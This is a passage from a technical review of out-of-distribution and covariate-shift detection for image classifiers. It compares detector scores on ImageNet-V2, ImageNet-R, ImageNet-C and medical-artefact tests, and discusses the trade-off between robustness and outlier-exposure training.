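On the two near shifts, all 14 post-hoc detectors scored between 50% and 61%. At the usual threshold, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 93% of ImageNet-V2 images, compared with 95% for a detector that flags images at random.

Far shifts are easier to detect, but the best score depends on the kind of change. On ImageNet-R, the three scores that measure features directly reached 86% to 87%, well above the energy score. This is probably because a drawing can change the features a lot in directions that have little effect on the logits. On ImageNet-C, the three scores had almost no advantage over the energy score.

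Some of these figures may be wrong. On both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, the results for the energy score, ASH and SCALE match each other to two decimals on all three metrics. The methods use different formulas, and their results differ on the other two datasets, so a copying error seems likely. The MSP result on ImageNet-R is also odd, because it is ten points below that of temperature scaling, which computes the same score after dividing the logits by a constant. The finding about near shifts does not depend on these rows, but the size of the gap between the energy score and ViM on ImageNet-R does.

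DisCoPatch reverses the pattern, which shows that the difficulty of a shift can depend on the detector. It does very well on the near shifts, but 12 of the 14 post-hoc detectors beat it on ImageNet-R. Gabetni and colleagues class it as supervised and describe it as a network trained to tell real images from synthetic ones, which fits its result on GenImage. Its success on ImageNet-V2 is harder to explain, since those images are all real photographs, but it may respond to traces of image processing, such as compression.

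### Whether near shifts can be detected at all

Gabetni and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detecting near shifts to overlap between the original and shifted distributions, but their own results suggest that the overlap is too small to explain it.

They trained a two-way classifier on features from the transformer's sixth block, using labelled examples of both ordinary and shifted images. On ImageNet-V2, it reached an AUROC of 97.1% and an FPR95 of 13.6%. It therefore accepted 95% of one group and 13.6% of the other. The total variation distance d between two distributions is at least the difference between the shares that any rule accepts, so here

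d ≥ 0.95 − 0.136 = 0.81.

With equal numbers of both kinds of image, the lowest possible error rate is then at most ½(1 − 0.81), or about 9%. The features contain enough information to detect most of these images, but the post-hoc scores do not use it. The result also depends on the network, since the same kind of classifier reached 88.1% with features from a ResNet-50.

This classifier learned from examples of the shift it would later have to detect. Lee and Kang's results on new classes suggest that it may have learned to recognise one dataset, perhaps from how its files were resized. An engineer could train a detector this way for a particular new camera, but not for an unexpected change.

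### Why middle layers separate these shifts best

Gabetni and colleagues also measured how far each dataset's average feature vector lies from that of the ImageNet validation images. The table gives the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction.

| Shifted images | Block 6 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| GenImage | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.037 | 0.344 |
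| ImageNet-C, mildest severity | 0.071 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-C, worst severity | 0.074 | 0.383 |

At block 6, corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) are about twice as far from ordinary ones as paintings and cartoons (ImageNet-R) are. In the final layer, ImageNet-R is further away than ImageNet-C at every severity except the worst. Since post-hoc scores usually use the final layer, this may be why the feature-based ones do better on ImageNet-R. However, a distance between averages is weak evidence about single images. In the final layer, GenImage is five times as far away as ImageNet-V2 but hardly any easier to detect.

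To choose a layer, they took 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 shifted images at a time and measured how clearly the two groups separated into clusters after each block. On all three clustering measures, the separation was clearest in the middle of the network, roughly blocks 3 to 7. Their explanation is that early blocks respond to edges, colours and textures, which many datasets share, while late blocks mainly keep information that helps identify the class. Middle blocks still contain information about how the image looks, in a form that separates datasets better. The explanation for early blocks is less convincing for noise and blur, which change the low-level properties those blocks respond to.

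The choice of layer also affected detectors that learn from a mixture of ordinary and shifted images. For five of these, including S-PUNA, which Gabetni and colleagues propose, the average AUROC was 1 to 10 points higher with features from block 6 than from block 11.

They also tested 12 anomaly detectors, which model the normal data without using class labels. The best, PaDiM, reached 85.6% on ImageNet-C, compared with 79.7% for the best post-hoc score. But no anomaly detector exceeded 64% on ImageNet-R or 56% on ImageNet-V2. A builder who tests detectors on blur and noise could therefore choose one that misses most drawings.

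### A second network and the BROAD tests

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 21 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They tuned the detectors on images of new classes rather than on covariate shifts.

The best of the 21 detectors reached 58.8% on ImageNet-V2, a near shift. The best post-hoc detector on the transformer, ViT-B/16, reached almost the same figure, 58.6%, although the two networks are quite different.

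On ImageNet-R, by contrast, the energy score reached 87.0%, ViM 87.9% and nearest neighbours 87.6%, while Mahalanobis distance reached only 69.8%. The large advantage of feature-based scores in the earlier table may therefore be specific to the transformer or come partly from the doubtful energy row.

Mondal and colleagues also used BROAD, a benchmark that covers several less common shifts. Two of its sets contain images from the generators Stable Diffusion and BigGAN. Two more contain photographs with tiny pixel changes made by the attack methods AutoAttack and PGD to fool a classifier. The last contains images with more than one correct label. The table gives AUROC in percent.

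| Score | Stable Diffusion | BigGAN | AutoAttack | PGD | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.9 | 41.4 | 82.4 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| Energy score | 73.1 | 42.4 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.0 | 37.9 | 86.0 | 64.9 | 53.9 |
| ViM | 76.1 | 38.3 | 85.8 | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| GradNorm | 55.4 | 75.6 | 81.2 | 53.9 | 51.1 |

On BigGAN images, 15 of the 21 detectors scored below 50%, so they tended to rank generated images as more typical of ImageNet than real photographs. This version of BigGAN generates images of a given class, which may show the class in an unusually standard way. GradNorm detected these images better than any other score but did poorly on most of the other sets.

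The opposite results for the two generators may help explain why GenImage, which mixes several generators, is so hard. A score that is too low for some generators and too high for others would give an average close to chance.

MSP was the best of the 21 detectors on images with several labels. If a photo contains both a dog and a bicycle, the classifier may split its probability between them, which lowers MSP. Both classes are in the training set, so the photo's features can still have close neighbours there.

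Averaged over all eight shifts, temperature scaling came first with 71.7%. PLF, a method from Mondal and colleagues that reshapes each activation with a piecewise linear curve, came second with 71.2%, and the energy score reached 69.0%. Temperature scaling's first place is doubtful because it beat plain MSP by 20 points on BigGAN images, although the two methods were within two points of each other on ImageNet's new-class tests. The better methods' averages also differ much less than each method's results vary across shifts.

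### Real changes in light and camera settings

Most of these test sets contain files that a program altered or generated. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) instead varied the lighting and camera settings. They displayed 2,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes on a screen in a dark room, then photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off and at different sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures. The resulting test set, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images. Photographs of a screen can't reproduce the way light falls on a solid object, but each original appears under many known settings.

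The changes made EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, much less accurate. It classified 88.1% of the original images correctly, but its accuracy averaged 58.1% over the manual camera settings in the test set. It reached 83.8% at the best manual setting and 51.4% with automatic exposure. Some images that looked poor to people were easy for the classifier, and some that looked clear were hard, so a person could not reliably identify the harmful settings by eye.

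With this classifier, MSP, ViM and ODIN (a variant of MSP that adjusts the input slightly and divides the logits by a constant) all clearly separated ordinary photographs from textures. The scores for the changed photographs in ImageNet-ES spread across the whole range between those two groups, so a threshold that accepts nearly all the ordinary photographs would also accept many of the changed ones.

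Baek and colleagues concluded that neither accepting nor flagging every changed image made sense, so they compared the detectors by how well they flagged wrong answers, which was Averly and Chao's goal. MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently beat ViM and ASH. ViM did best on five sets of new classes, so a builder who chose it for those results would have picked one of the two worst detectors for this camera.

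ViM's average score even rose steeply at the settings where accuracy approached zero. Baek and colleagues attribute ViM's errors to its failure to detect unfamiliar features in the shifted images. Short feature vectors may also contribute. An almost black or white image is nearly a flat colour, and such images often produce short feature vectors. The residual is then short too, and the ViM score can rise if the residual shrinks by more than the energy score falls.

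### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Anthony and colleagues found that an artefact can be harder to detect the less it resembles anything in the training images. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors could find images that contained ink or a colour chart.

The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although red is closer to the colour of a lesion. The researchers call this the Invisible Gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

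They tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 combinations of settings. They counted a colour as similar if its average red, green and blue values were close to those of the lesions, which meant red for ink, and red, orange and yellow for charts. When the artefact's colour was dissimilar, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for methods that use the classifier's output or last layer.

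A smaller drop does not mean a detector is better. On colour charts, MSP scored 57.5% for similar colours and 55.4% for dissimilar ones, while Mahalanobis distance scored 96.7% and 95.4%. But on non-red ink, MSP scored 68.7% and Mahalanobis distance scored 63.6%.

#### The controls

Red charts might differ from blue ones in more than colour, such as in size or position, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. When they turned the red, orange and yellow charts black, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. When they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, the AUROC rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. Colour has some effect, but on charts it is small.

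A chest X-ray experiment gives stronger evidence that the classifier's task matters. The classifier had to recognise enlarged hearts, and hearts look bright on X-rays. The researchers added small squares of varying brightness, each covering 1% of the image. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by an average of 6.3% AUROC. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares were easier to detect, by 4.3%. The squares were the same in both tests, so the reversal must come from the change to the hearts.

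The size of the effect is less certain. Only 22 skin images had red ink and no other ink colour. The researchers also chose the best settings separately for each kind of artefact, which someone building a detector cannot do without examples of the artefacts. In some layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple.

A test with metal nuts raises another doubt. The nearest-neighbour AUROC was 71.0% for blue ink, which counted as similar to the metal, and 36.9% for black ink, which did not. But the two inks were almost equally far from the metal's average colour, at distances of 40.9 and 45.1, with the cutoff for similarity at 42. This small difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points in AUROC, and there were only eight images of each ink.

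#### High-variance directions

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how the features vary in training. They found the directions in which the training features vary most, then measured how well each direction separated artefacts of similar and dissimilar colours. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better (rank correlation 0.47).

Mahalanobis distance gives high-variance directions less weight. Suppose black ink moves the features 6 units in a direction with variance 36, while red ink moves them 2 units in a direction with variance 1. Black ink adds 6²/36 = 1 to the squared distance, and red ink adds 2²/1 = 4. The detector therefore finds the red ink more easily, even though the black ink moved the features three times as far.

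This explanation can't be complete. The nearest-neighbour score does not divide by the variance, yet its AUROC was about 15 points higher for red ink than for the other colours. A large spread in the training features may still give black-ink images some close neighbours. But the effect also appeared in some detectors that run separately from the lesion classifier, such as Deep SVDD, which trains its own network on the images. What the lesion classifier learned cannot explain the effect in those detectors.

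#### Attempted remedies

The missed artefacts lowered the classifier's accuracy, purple ink by about 20 points and black ink by about 9. Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies.

The first was to randomly vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Strong variation reduced the nearest-neighbour gap on ink from about 15 points to 10, but it widened the gap for CoP, another feature-based method, from 6 points to 10. Strong variation also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

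The other remedy was to remove the five feature directions that best separated the colours before computing the score. The researchers found these directions using colour charts and then tested the detectors on ink. This narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods, but not all. The remedy requires examples of artefacts in different colours, so builders can no longer do entirely without target data. It might not help with differences in texture or shape.

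### Do generative models do better?

A generative model learns the distribution of the images, so it seems well suited to detecting a change in P(X). Gabetni and colleagues tested three detectors based on diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath 6D | 62.4 | 52.6 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
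| Lift Map Det | 62.1 | 50.3 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| DDPM-OOD | 63.0 | 51.3 | 63.0 | 53.2 |

All three did slightly better than the post-hoc scores on ImageNet-V2 but were close to chance on GenImage. Generated images may be easy for another generative model to reproduce, which would make them look typical. On ImageNet-R, the diffusion detectors did much worse than ViM.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* discusses why a model's likelihood can mislead, focusing on normalizing flows. These models transform an image reversibly into simple random noise, so they can compute its exact likelihood. Earlier work found that they often give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. One reason may be that they learn how neighbouring pixels relate better than they learn what the image shows.

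Another possible reason is that the most likely image need not be a typical one. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent pixel values, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, its log density is −½ Σ xᵢ². A flat image, with every value at 0, has the highest log density, but the distribution practically never produces one. The squares in a random image add up to about 1,000, so its log density is about 500 lower. By the same logic, blurring a photograph could raise its likelihood. Typicality tests address this by flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

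The paper proposes CovariateFlow, which models only the fine detail of an image. A filter blurs the image x to get a smooth version x_L, and the remainder x_H = x − x_L contains edges, texture and noise. A normalizing flow learns p(x_H | x_L), which describes the detail expected given the smooth version. If a sensor adds grain to a photo of a dog, the smooth version hardly changes, but the detail becomes unlikely. The final score combines the likelihood with a measure of typicality.

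*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* reports accurate detection of corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and from 200 ImageNet classes. Its definition of covariate shift requires smoothed versions of the images to keep the same distribution. This suits noise better than a change of style, because a pencil sketch differs from a photograph even after blurring.

Generative detectors may have an advantage when the artefact's colour varies. In the skin-lesion tests of Anthony and colleagues, only one of the 40 methods showed no drop in performance on any of the three sets. It was a diffusion-based detector that measured how accurately it could reconstruct each image, and it never used the lesion classifier. A related detector, which compared images and reconstructions in a different way, did show a drop on at least one set.

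### Why a score can hide new classes and still miss the shift

The energy score often ranks paintings of known classes below photographs of new ones, yet it fails to flag many of those paintings. The first result compares the paintings with photographs of new classes, while the second compares them with ordinary photographs of known classes. A shift can hide new classes by lowering the scores of known classes just to the level of new ones, and scores at that level still overlap heavily with those of ordinary photographs.

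A rough calculation shows how closely the results fit together. Suppose the scores of ordinary photographs, new classes and ImageNet-R follow normal curves of equal width. If the average scores of two groups differ by g standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(g / √2),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The energy score separates ordinary photographs from the new classes of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of 79.9%, so new classes score about 1.19 standard deviations lower. Mondal and colleagues measured 87.0% for ImageNet-R, so its images score about 1.60 standard deviations lower than ordinary ones. The known classes in ImageNet-R therefore score 0.41 below the new classes. The formula predicts an AUROC of 39% when the detector has to accept the first group and flag the second. The measured value was 38.9%.

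The same calculation predicts 49% for MSP and 37% for ViM, close to the measured 48.0% and 35.9%. For nearest neighbours, it predicts 18%, but the measured value was 36.9%. The data come from different sets of networks, and real scores don't follow normal curves exactly, so the good matches may be partly luck.

A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs lies 1.64 standard deviations below their average score, just under the average for ImageNet-R. With that threshold, the detector would accept about 52% of the renditions. ViM, which had a similar AUROC on the transformer, actually accepted 57%. So a shift large enough to make known classes score lower than new ones can still leave about half of the shifted images unflagged.

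Near shifts harm new-class detection less, but they are much harder to detect. The energy score's AUROC of 58.6% on ImageNet-V2 corresponds to a difference in mean score of only 0.31 standard deviations. By the same formula, the detector would accept 91% of the shifted images, while new-class detection would fall only from 80% to about 73%.

These limits apply to single images. If a new camera lowers scores by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, the mean score of 100 independent images falls by about three standard errors, which a monitoring system could detect. But the system could not identify which images had changed, and the mean could also fall because new classes had appeared or difficult known classes had become more common.

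## Whether one classifier can both tolerate and detect shift

The post-hoc scores in the last section hardly detected near shifts, even when the network's features held enough information to detect them. Li and colleagues argue that designing a better score won't be enough, because a classifier trained only on its own classes doesn't compute what a detector needs. They add that the more robust a classifier is to changes in its inputs, the less its output can reveal about those changes.

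### The argument against classifier-based detection

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes.
2. Its logits express doubt about which known label applies.
3. Its features measure distance in a space built for that same task.
4. So neither the logits nor the features answer whether an input came from another distribution.

The second premise matters because doubt about the label can occur without doubt about the source, and vice versa. A classifier may be unsure how to label a familiar kind of image, such as the photo of a dog and a bicycle in the last section. Conversely, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on automobiles and trucks was about as confident on photos of dogs as on photos of trucks.

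They reject ensembles and Bayesian methods for the same reason. These methods estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, which they argue would vanish with unlimited data even though out-of-distribution inputs would still exist. This argument holds for the linear final layer in their demonstration. It's less clear for a whole network, because the outline and fur rules described earlier would still disagree about sketches no matter how many photographs the training set contained.

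The first premise is too strong. Training doesn't favor keeping information that is useless for classification, but networks keep much of it anyway, as Gabetni and colleagues found in a transformer's middle layer.

The conclusion also applies to generative models, because part of the argument is an objection to detecting shift without data from the other distribution. The probability that an input x came from that distribution rises with the ratio p(x | other) / p(x | training), and training data alone give no information about the numerator. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other data follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. The ratio is exp(2x − 2), so the best rule flags large values of x, with an AUROC of 92.1%. A detector that used the exact training density would have an AUROC of 85.5%, because it would flag −2 as readily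 as 2, although −2 is much more likely to be a training value.

### What the tests measured

Li and colleagues tested how well the features of four networks trained on ImageNet can separate ordinary photographs from images of new classes. They fitted a linear classifier to features of both, and call it an oracle because a real detector wouldn't have the new-class examples. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate held-out images of the two kinds. No linear rule on those features could do much better, but a non-linear classifier or another layer might, so their term for the shortfall, "irreducible", is too strong.

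Human annotators gave some ImageNet photographs several correct labels. The logit-based scores separated these photographs from the new classes of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The photographs come from the same distribution as the training set, so any detector meant to flag a change of distribution is wrong to give them low scores.

They also measured FPR95 for 14 networks on three sets of new classes. MSP accepted 66.5% of the new-class images on average, and the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the predicted probabilities each accepted more than 60%. The rate varied widely between networks. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer trained without labels on an internet-scale image collection.

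With that DINOv2 model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still a little over 5%. The best of six ordinary detection scores did considerably worse, but using new-class images to choose the most useful feature directions closed much of the gap. So for large models, the main problem seems to be finding the relevant information, since the features already contain most of it. This supports the third premise more than the first.

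Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured a similar gap by switching off random parts of a network and recording how its internal representation of each input changed. Across 19 tests, a linear classifier given labelled examples of the new class reached an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. The gap was smaller for office memos held out of training, where the linear classifier scored 98.5% and Mahalanobis distance scored 93.7%. It was larger for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, where the linear classifier scored 88.2% and no detector exceeded 60%.

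Almost all of this evidence concerns new classes. One exception is Li and colleagues' test of a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shifted data, SNLI, have the same three labels, but the sentences come from image captions. FPR95 was 95% to 96%, no better than flagging sentences at random. Under failure detection, though, accepting the captions was right if the model judged them correctly.

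### Why robustness removes the signal

If a classifier is perfectly robust to a covariate shift, its logits cannot reveal that shift, whatever else the network learns. Let f(x) be the logits for an image x, and let T be a change that keeps the label, such as a slight blur. A perfectly robust classifier has f(T(x)) = f(x). Any score computed from the logits is then the same for the sharp and blurred images, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 50%.

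Real classifiers are only partly robust, so their scores still carry some signal of a shift. Suppose a blur lowers the average score by one standard deviation. With the normal curves used at the end of the last section, the AUROC is 76%. If training on blurred copies reduces the drop to 0.2 standard deviations, the classifier becomes more robust and the detector's AUROC falls to 56% as a result. Li and colleagues point out that much of the design of image classifiers aims for this robustness, including the architecture of convolutional networks and training on altered copies of images.

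A robust classifier loses a signal that is needed only to detect shift. Robustness should help a detector find new classes, because a blurred image of a dog keeps the high score of a sharp one and so is less likely to be mistaken for a new class.

Liang and colleagues suspect that good generalisation can harm new-class detection too. Extra training images did not consistently improve detectors built on CLIP, and they hypothesise that fine-tuned CLIP models become overconfident and assign unfamiliar objects to known classes. The reverse effect, in which training for detection reduces robustness, is better documented.

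### Outlier exposure and its cost

Adding a post-hoc score reduces the classifier's accuracy little, if at all. Accuracy stayed about the same on average even when Guglielmo and Masana classified corrupted CIFAR-10 images using activations edited by methods such as RAS. Retraining the classifier to improve detection poses a greater risk to accuracy.

The usual way to do this is outlier exposure, in which the network also trains on auxiliary outliers, images from outside its classes. The loss is

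cross-entropy on the training images + α × cross-entropy between the prediction and equal probabilities, on the outliers,

where α sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, that term is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 10%. The network thus learns to be unsure about outliers, which lowers their MSP.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from a collection of small photographs. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But it reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%. These included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and photographs of the same classes from two other collections, so the drop was not limited to corrupted images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell as well.

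Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found the same pattern with several training methods. When they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, a network trained without outliers classified 87.4% correctly, and one trained with outlier exposure classified 72.6% correctly. Outlier exposure improved FPR95 on new classes from 42.0% to 6.6%. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed (96.1% without outlier exposure and 96.0% with it), so an engineer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the drop on noisy photographs.

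They also varied the weight of the outlier term. With a similar method that trains the energy score, a very small weight reduced FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7%, while the error rate on noisy images stayed at about 9.5%. A weight a thousand times larger reduced FPR95 to 6.1% but raised the error rate to 24.4%.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and colleagues call this the sensitive-robust dilemma and give a theorem to explain it. Let U be the average outlier loss on new-class test images. Its minimum is log K, which the network reaches by giving all K classes equal probability. In slightly simplified form, the theorem is

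loss on shifted images ≥ C − √(2(U − log K)) − 2d,

where C is a constant that depends on the type of network and on the two sets of images. As training for detection brings U down to log K, the square root goes to zero, and the lowest possible loss on shifted images rises to C − 2d.

The quantity d measures how much networks' predictions can differ between shifted images and new-class images. For any two networks of the same type, the disagreement between their predictions can be averaged over each kind of image, and d is the largest possible difference between the two averages. If d is small, a network whose predictions are uncertain for foxes must also have rather uncertain predictions for noisy dogs, but if d is large, the bound may be too low to rule anything out.

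Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited because new classes vary so much that some resemble the known ones. This doesn't quite follow, because d depends on averages over all the images, so a few lookalikes need not make it small. Large networks are also flexible enough to treat noisy photographs of dogs very differently from sharp photographs of house numbers.

A second limit is that the theorem concerns cross-entropy loss, which can rise without accuracy falling. Suppose a ten-class network always gives the correct class a probability of 19% and each other class 9%. It is right every time, but its loss is 1.66, compared with 0.05 for a network that gives the correct class 95%. The theorem makes a conflict plausible, but the evidence that accuracy falls comes from the experiments.

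The theorem covers training that pushes the predicted probabilities towards equality. Training based on the energy score doesn't do this directly, so it needs a separate argument. Lowering an outlier's energy score pushes each logit down in proportion to its softmax probability. With logits of (6, 1, 0), about 99% of the push falls on the largest, so the logits become more equal and the network's predictions less confident.

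### Two attempts to avoid the cost

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) studies networks trained on unlabelled images collected while the network is in use. Some of these images are ordinary, some are shifted and some come from new classes. An earlier method, WOODS, trains the network to flag as many of them as possible while still accepting the labelled training images. This puts the boundary right next to the training images, so noisy photos of dogs are wrongly flagged even when dogs are a known class, and the network learns to be unsure about them.

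SCONE requires the training images to have energy scores above a positive margin, while the boundary stays at zero. Raising the scores of the training images also raises those of similar images. The supporting theory assumes that every shifted image is close in feature space to a training image of the same class, which is more plausible for light noise than for sketches. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 84.7% with SCONE and 52.8% with WOODS.

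DUL, a method from Zhang and colleagues, instead separates two kinds of uncertainty. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give the first class an average probability of 90%, but the standard deviation is about 0.03 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second. DUL trains the network to widen this spread on outliers while keeping the average prediction unchanged, and the detector uses the spread as its score.

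The table shows their results in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the outliers come from its other 800 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy on noisy images | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | ImageNet-200, accuracy on noisy images | ImageNet-200, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 87.4 | 42.0 | 74.8 | 58.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6 | 6.6 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
| Energy-score training | 79.0 | 3.6 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
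| SCONE | 78.8 | 7.0 | 74.9 | 52.5 |
| DUL | 88.0 | 5.9 | 75.6 | 49.1 |

DUL kept its accuracy on noisy images and still detected new classes well. SCONE lost accuracy on noisy images in this comparison, and WOODS was slightly more accurate than SCONE, at 80.1%. SCONE probably lost accuracy because the outliers all came from new classes, whereas it was designed for a mixture that includes shifted images of known classes.

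On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure did almost no harm, but it also helped little. Its FPR95 was 53.6%, worse than the 51.9% that the energy score achieved on a network trained without outliers. The severe trade-off therefore appears mainly on small images, where outlier training has a strong effect.

DUL shows that a classifier can tolerate noise while detecting new classes, but not that it can also detect the noise, because the spread isn't trained to respond to a noisy image of a known class, such as a dog.

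### Using earlier layers

A robust classifier should give the same output for a sharp and a blurred photo of a dog, but its intermediate activations can differ. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compares the strongest activations at four stages of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Photographs of house numbers produced very different activations from CIFAR-10 images in the early stages and more similar ones later. Held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced similar activations early and more different ones later. House numbers differ from the training images in class as well as style, so this is indirect evidence about covariate shift.

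*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) provides a more direct test. Its method, SAID, rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a large set of units, only a few of which are active for any one image. On each of three covariate-shifted versions of ImageNet, intermediate layers gave a higher AUROC than the final layer. Together with the layer comparisons in the previous section, this supports the reply that a shift can leave a network's output unchanged and still be detectable in its intermediate layers.

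Choosing which layer to use for an unknown shift is harder. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that combining layers can improve detection, but the best combination differs greatly between datasets. A builder who doesn't know what will change therefore can't be sure of choosing well, which is a milder form of the third premise.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, train different layers for different purposes. In a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, layers whose features clustered tightly by class were better at detecting new classes (correlation 0.77) but less useful for learning new tasks (correlation −0.60). Their design keeps features varied in the main network and forces them into tight clusters in an added part near the output. They use "generalisation" to mean reusing features to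 learn new classes, so the result does not establish a trade-off between detecting new classes and tolerating blur. It does suggest that one layer need not serve both purposes.

### Training on several domains

A network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons may learn to ignore style and still detect new classes in sketches. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* using PACS, an image dataset with seven classes in four styles. They trained on three styles with one class left out, then tried to detect that class in the fourth style.

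With plain training on the three styles, the energy score had an AUROC of 80.1%. With three established methods for generalising across styles, it had between 74.1% and 81.1%, a gain of at most one percentage point. All of these networks trained on several styles, so the comparison doesn't show how much training on more than one style helped.

Their own method, SODIUM, starts with a generator that learns to separate an image's content from its style. The method then has two parts. The first changes the style of a training image and penalises the network if its features change. The second mixes the content of two classes to create artificial outliers and trains the network to give them low energy scores. With only the first part, the energy score's AUROC was 80.9%, barely above plain training, although the AUROC of a score based on feature density rose from 55.6% to 73.0%. With both parts,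 the energy score's AUROC reached 87.9%, and average classification accuracy was slightly higher than with plain training (85.9% against 84.5%). On another benchmark, detection also improved, but accuracy fell by two points.

So variety helps mainly when combined with outliers. Later work extends the approach. *MADOD* (2024) treats some known classes as unknown during training, and *Feature-Space Semantic Invariance* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2024) reports AUROC gains of 9.1% to 18.9% on coloured digits. These methods are meant to detect new classes in an unfamiliar style while ignoring the style itself. They don't help detect the change of style, and the invariance they train for probably makes it harder to detect.

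The test is also easier in one respect than the full-spectrum tests described earlier, because the known and new classes both appear in the unfamiliar style. The detector doesn't have to rank a sketch of a dog above a photograph of a toothbrush. Even so, a shared change can leave a detector no better than chance. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), known and new classes undergo the same corruption, as they would in a change of weather, and the AUROC of detectors that rely on statistics from the training data drops to about 50%.

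### Outliers that resemble the shift

Outlier exposure works best when the outliers resemble what the detector will meet. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* examines this in detail. With CIFAR-10 and 300,000 random images as outliers, the method raised MSP's average AUROC on six sets of new images from 93.4% to 98.6%. With ImageNet, it made detection of covariate shift worse:

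| Training of a ResNet-50, scored by maximum logit | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 67.9 | 86.7 |
| Outliers from Places (scenes) | 61.8 | 80.5 |
| Outliers from YFCC15M (varied web photographs) | 64.1 | 82.0 |

The figures are AUROC in percent. To explain the contrast, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* measures the average feature distance from each test image to its nearest outliers. Detection is worse when that distance is larger, and a second distance measure gives the same result. The images most similar to a test image usually came from the outlier set in the small-scale tests but often did not in the ImageNet tests, where the scenes and web photographs don't look much like the paintings or corrupted photographs.

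The same paper also combines tolerance and detection in one measure. A decision counts as correct if the detector accepts an image that the classifier gets right, or flags a shifted image that the classifier gets wrong. With MSP, the share of correct decisions, averaged over all thresholds, was 66.1% for plain training and 62.3% for outlier exposure with web photographs, so the unsuitable outliers made the system worse overall on this measure.

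Giving the network an extra class for "anything else" has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Outlier exposure can work even for covariate shift when the training outliers closely match the shifted test inputs. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) reports a test of outlier exposure with corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The corruption type was the same in training and testing, but the severity differed. Training on mild corruption and testing on severe gave an average AUROC of 98%, and the reverse gave 89%. For the hardest type of corruption, the figures were 78% and 65%, so the method can fail when the severity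 differs, even if the type of corruption is the same.

Outlier exposure with blurred dogs conflicts with tolerating blur if the same network has to classify the images, because it trains the network to give a blurred dog equal probabilities for every class. A separate detector that uses the classifier's features or its own network can learn to recognise blur without changing how the classifier labels the dog.

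## When the training set is not clean or the other data are mixed

Most of the detectors described so far start from a clean in-distribution set. For a classifier of cats and dogs, "clean" can mean three things:

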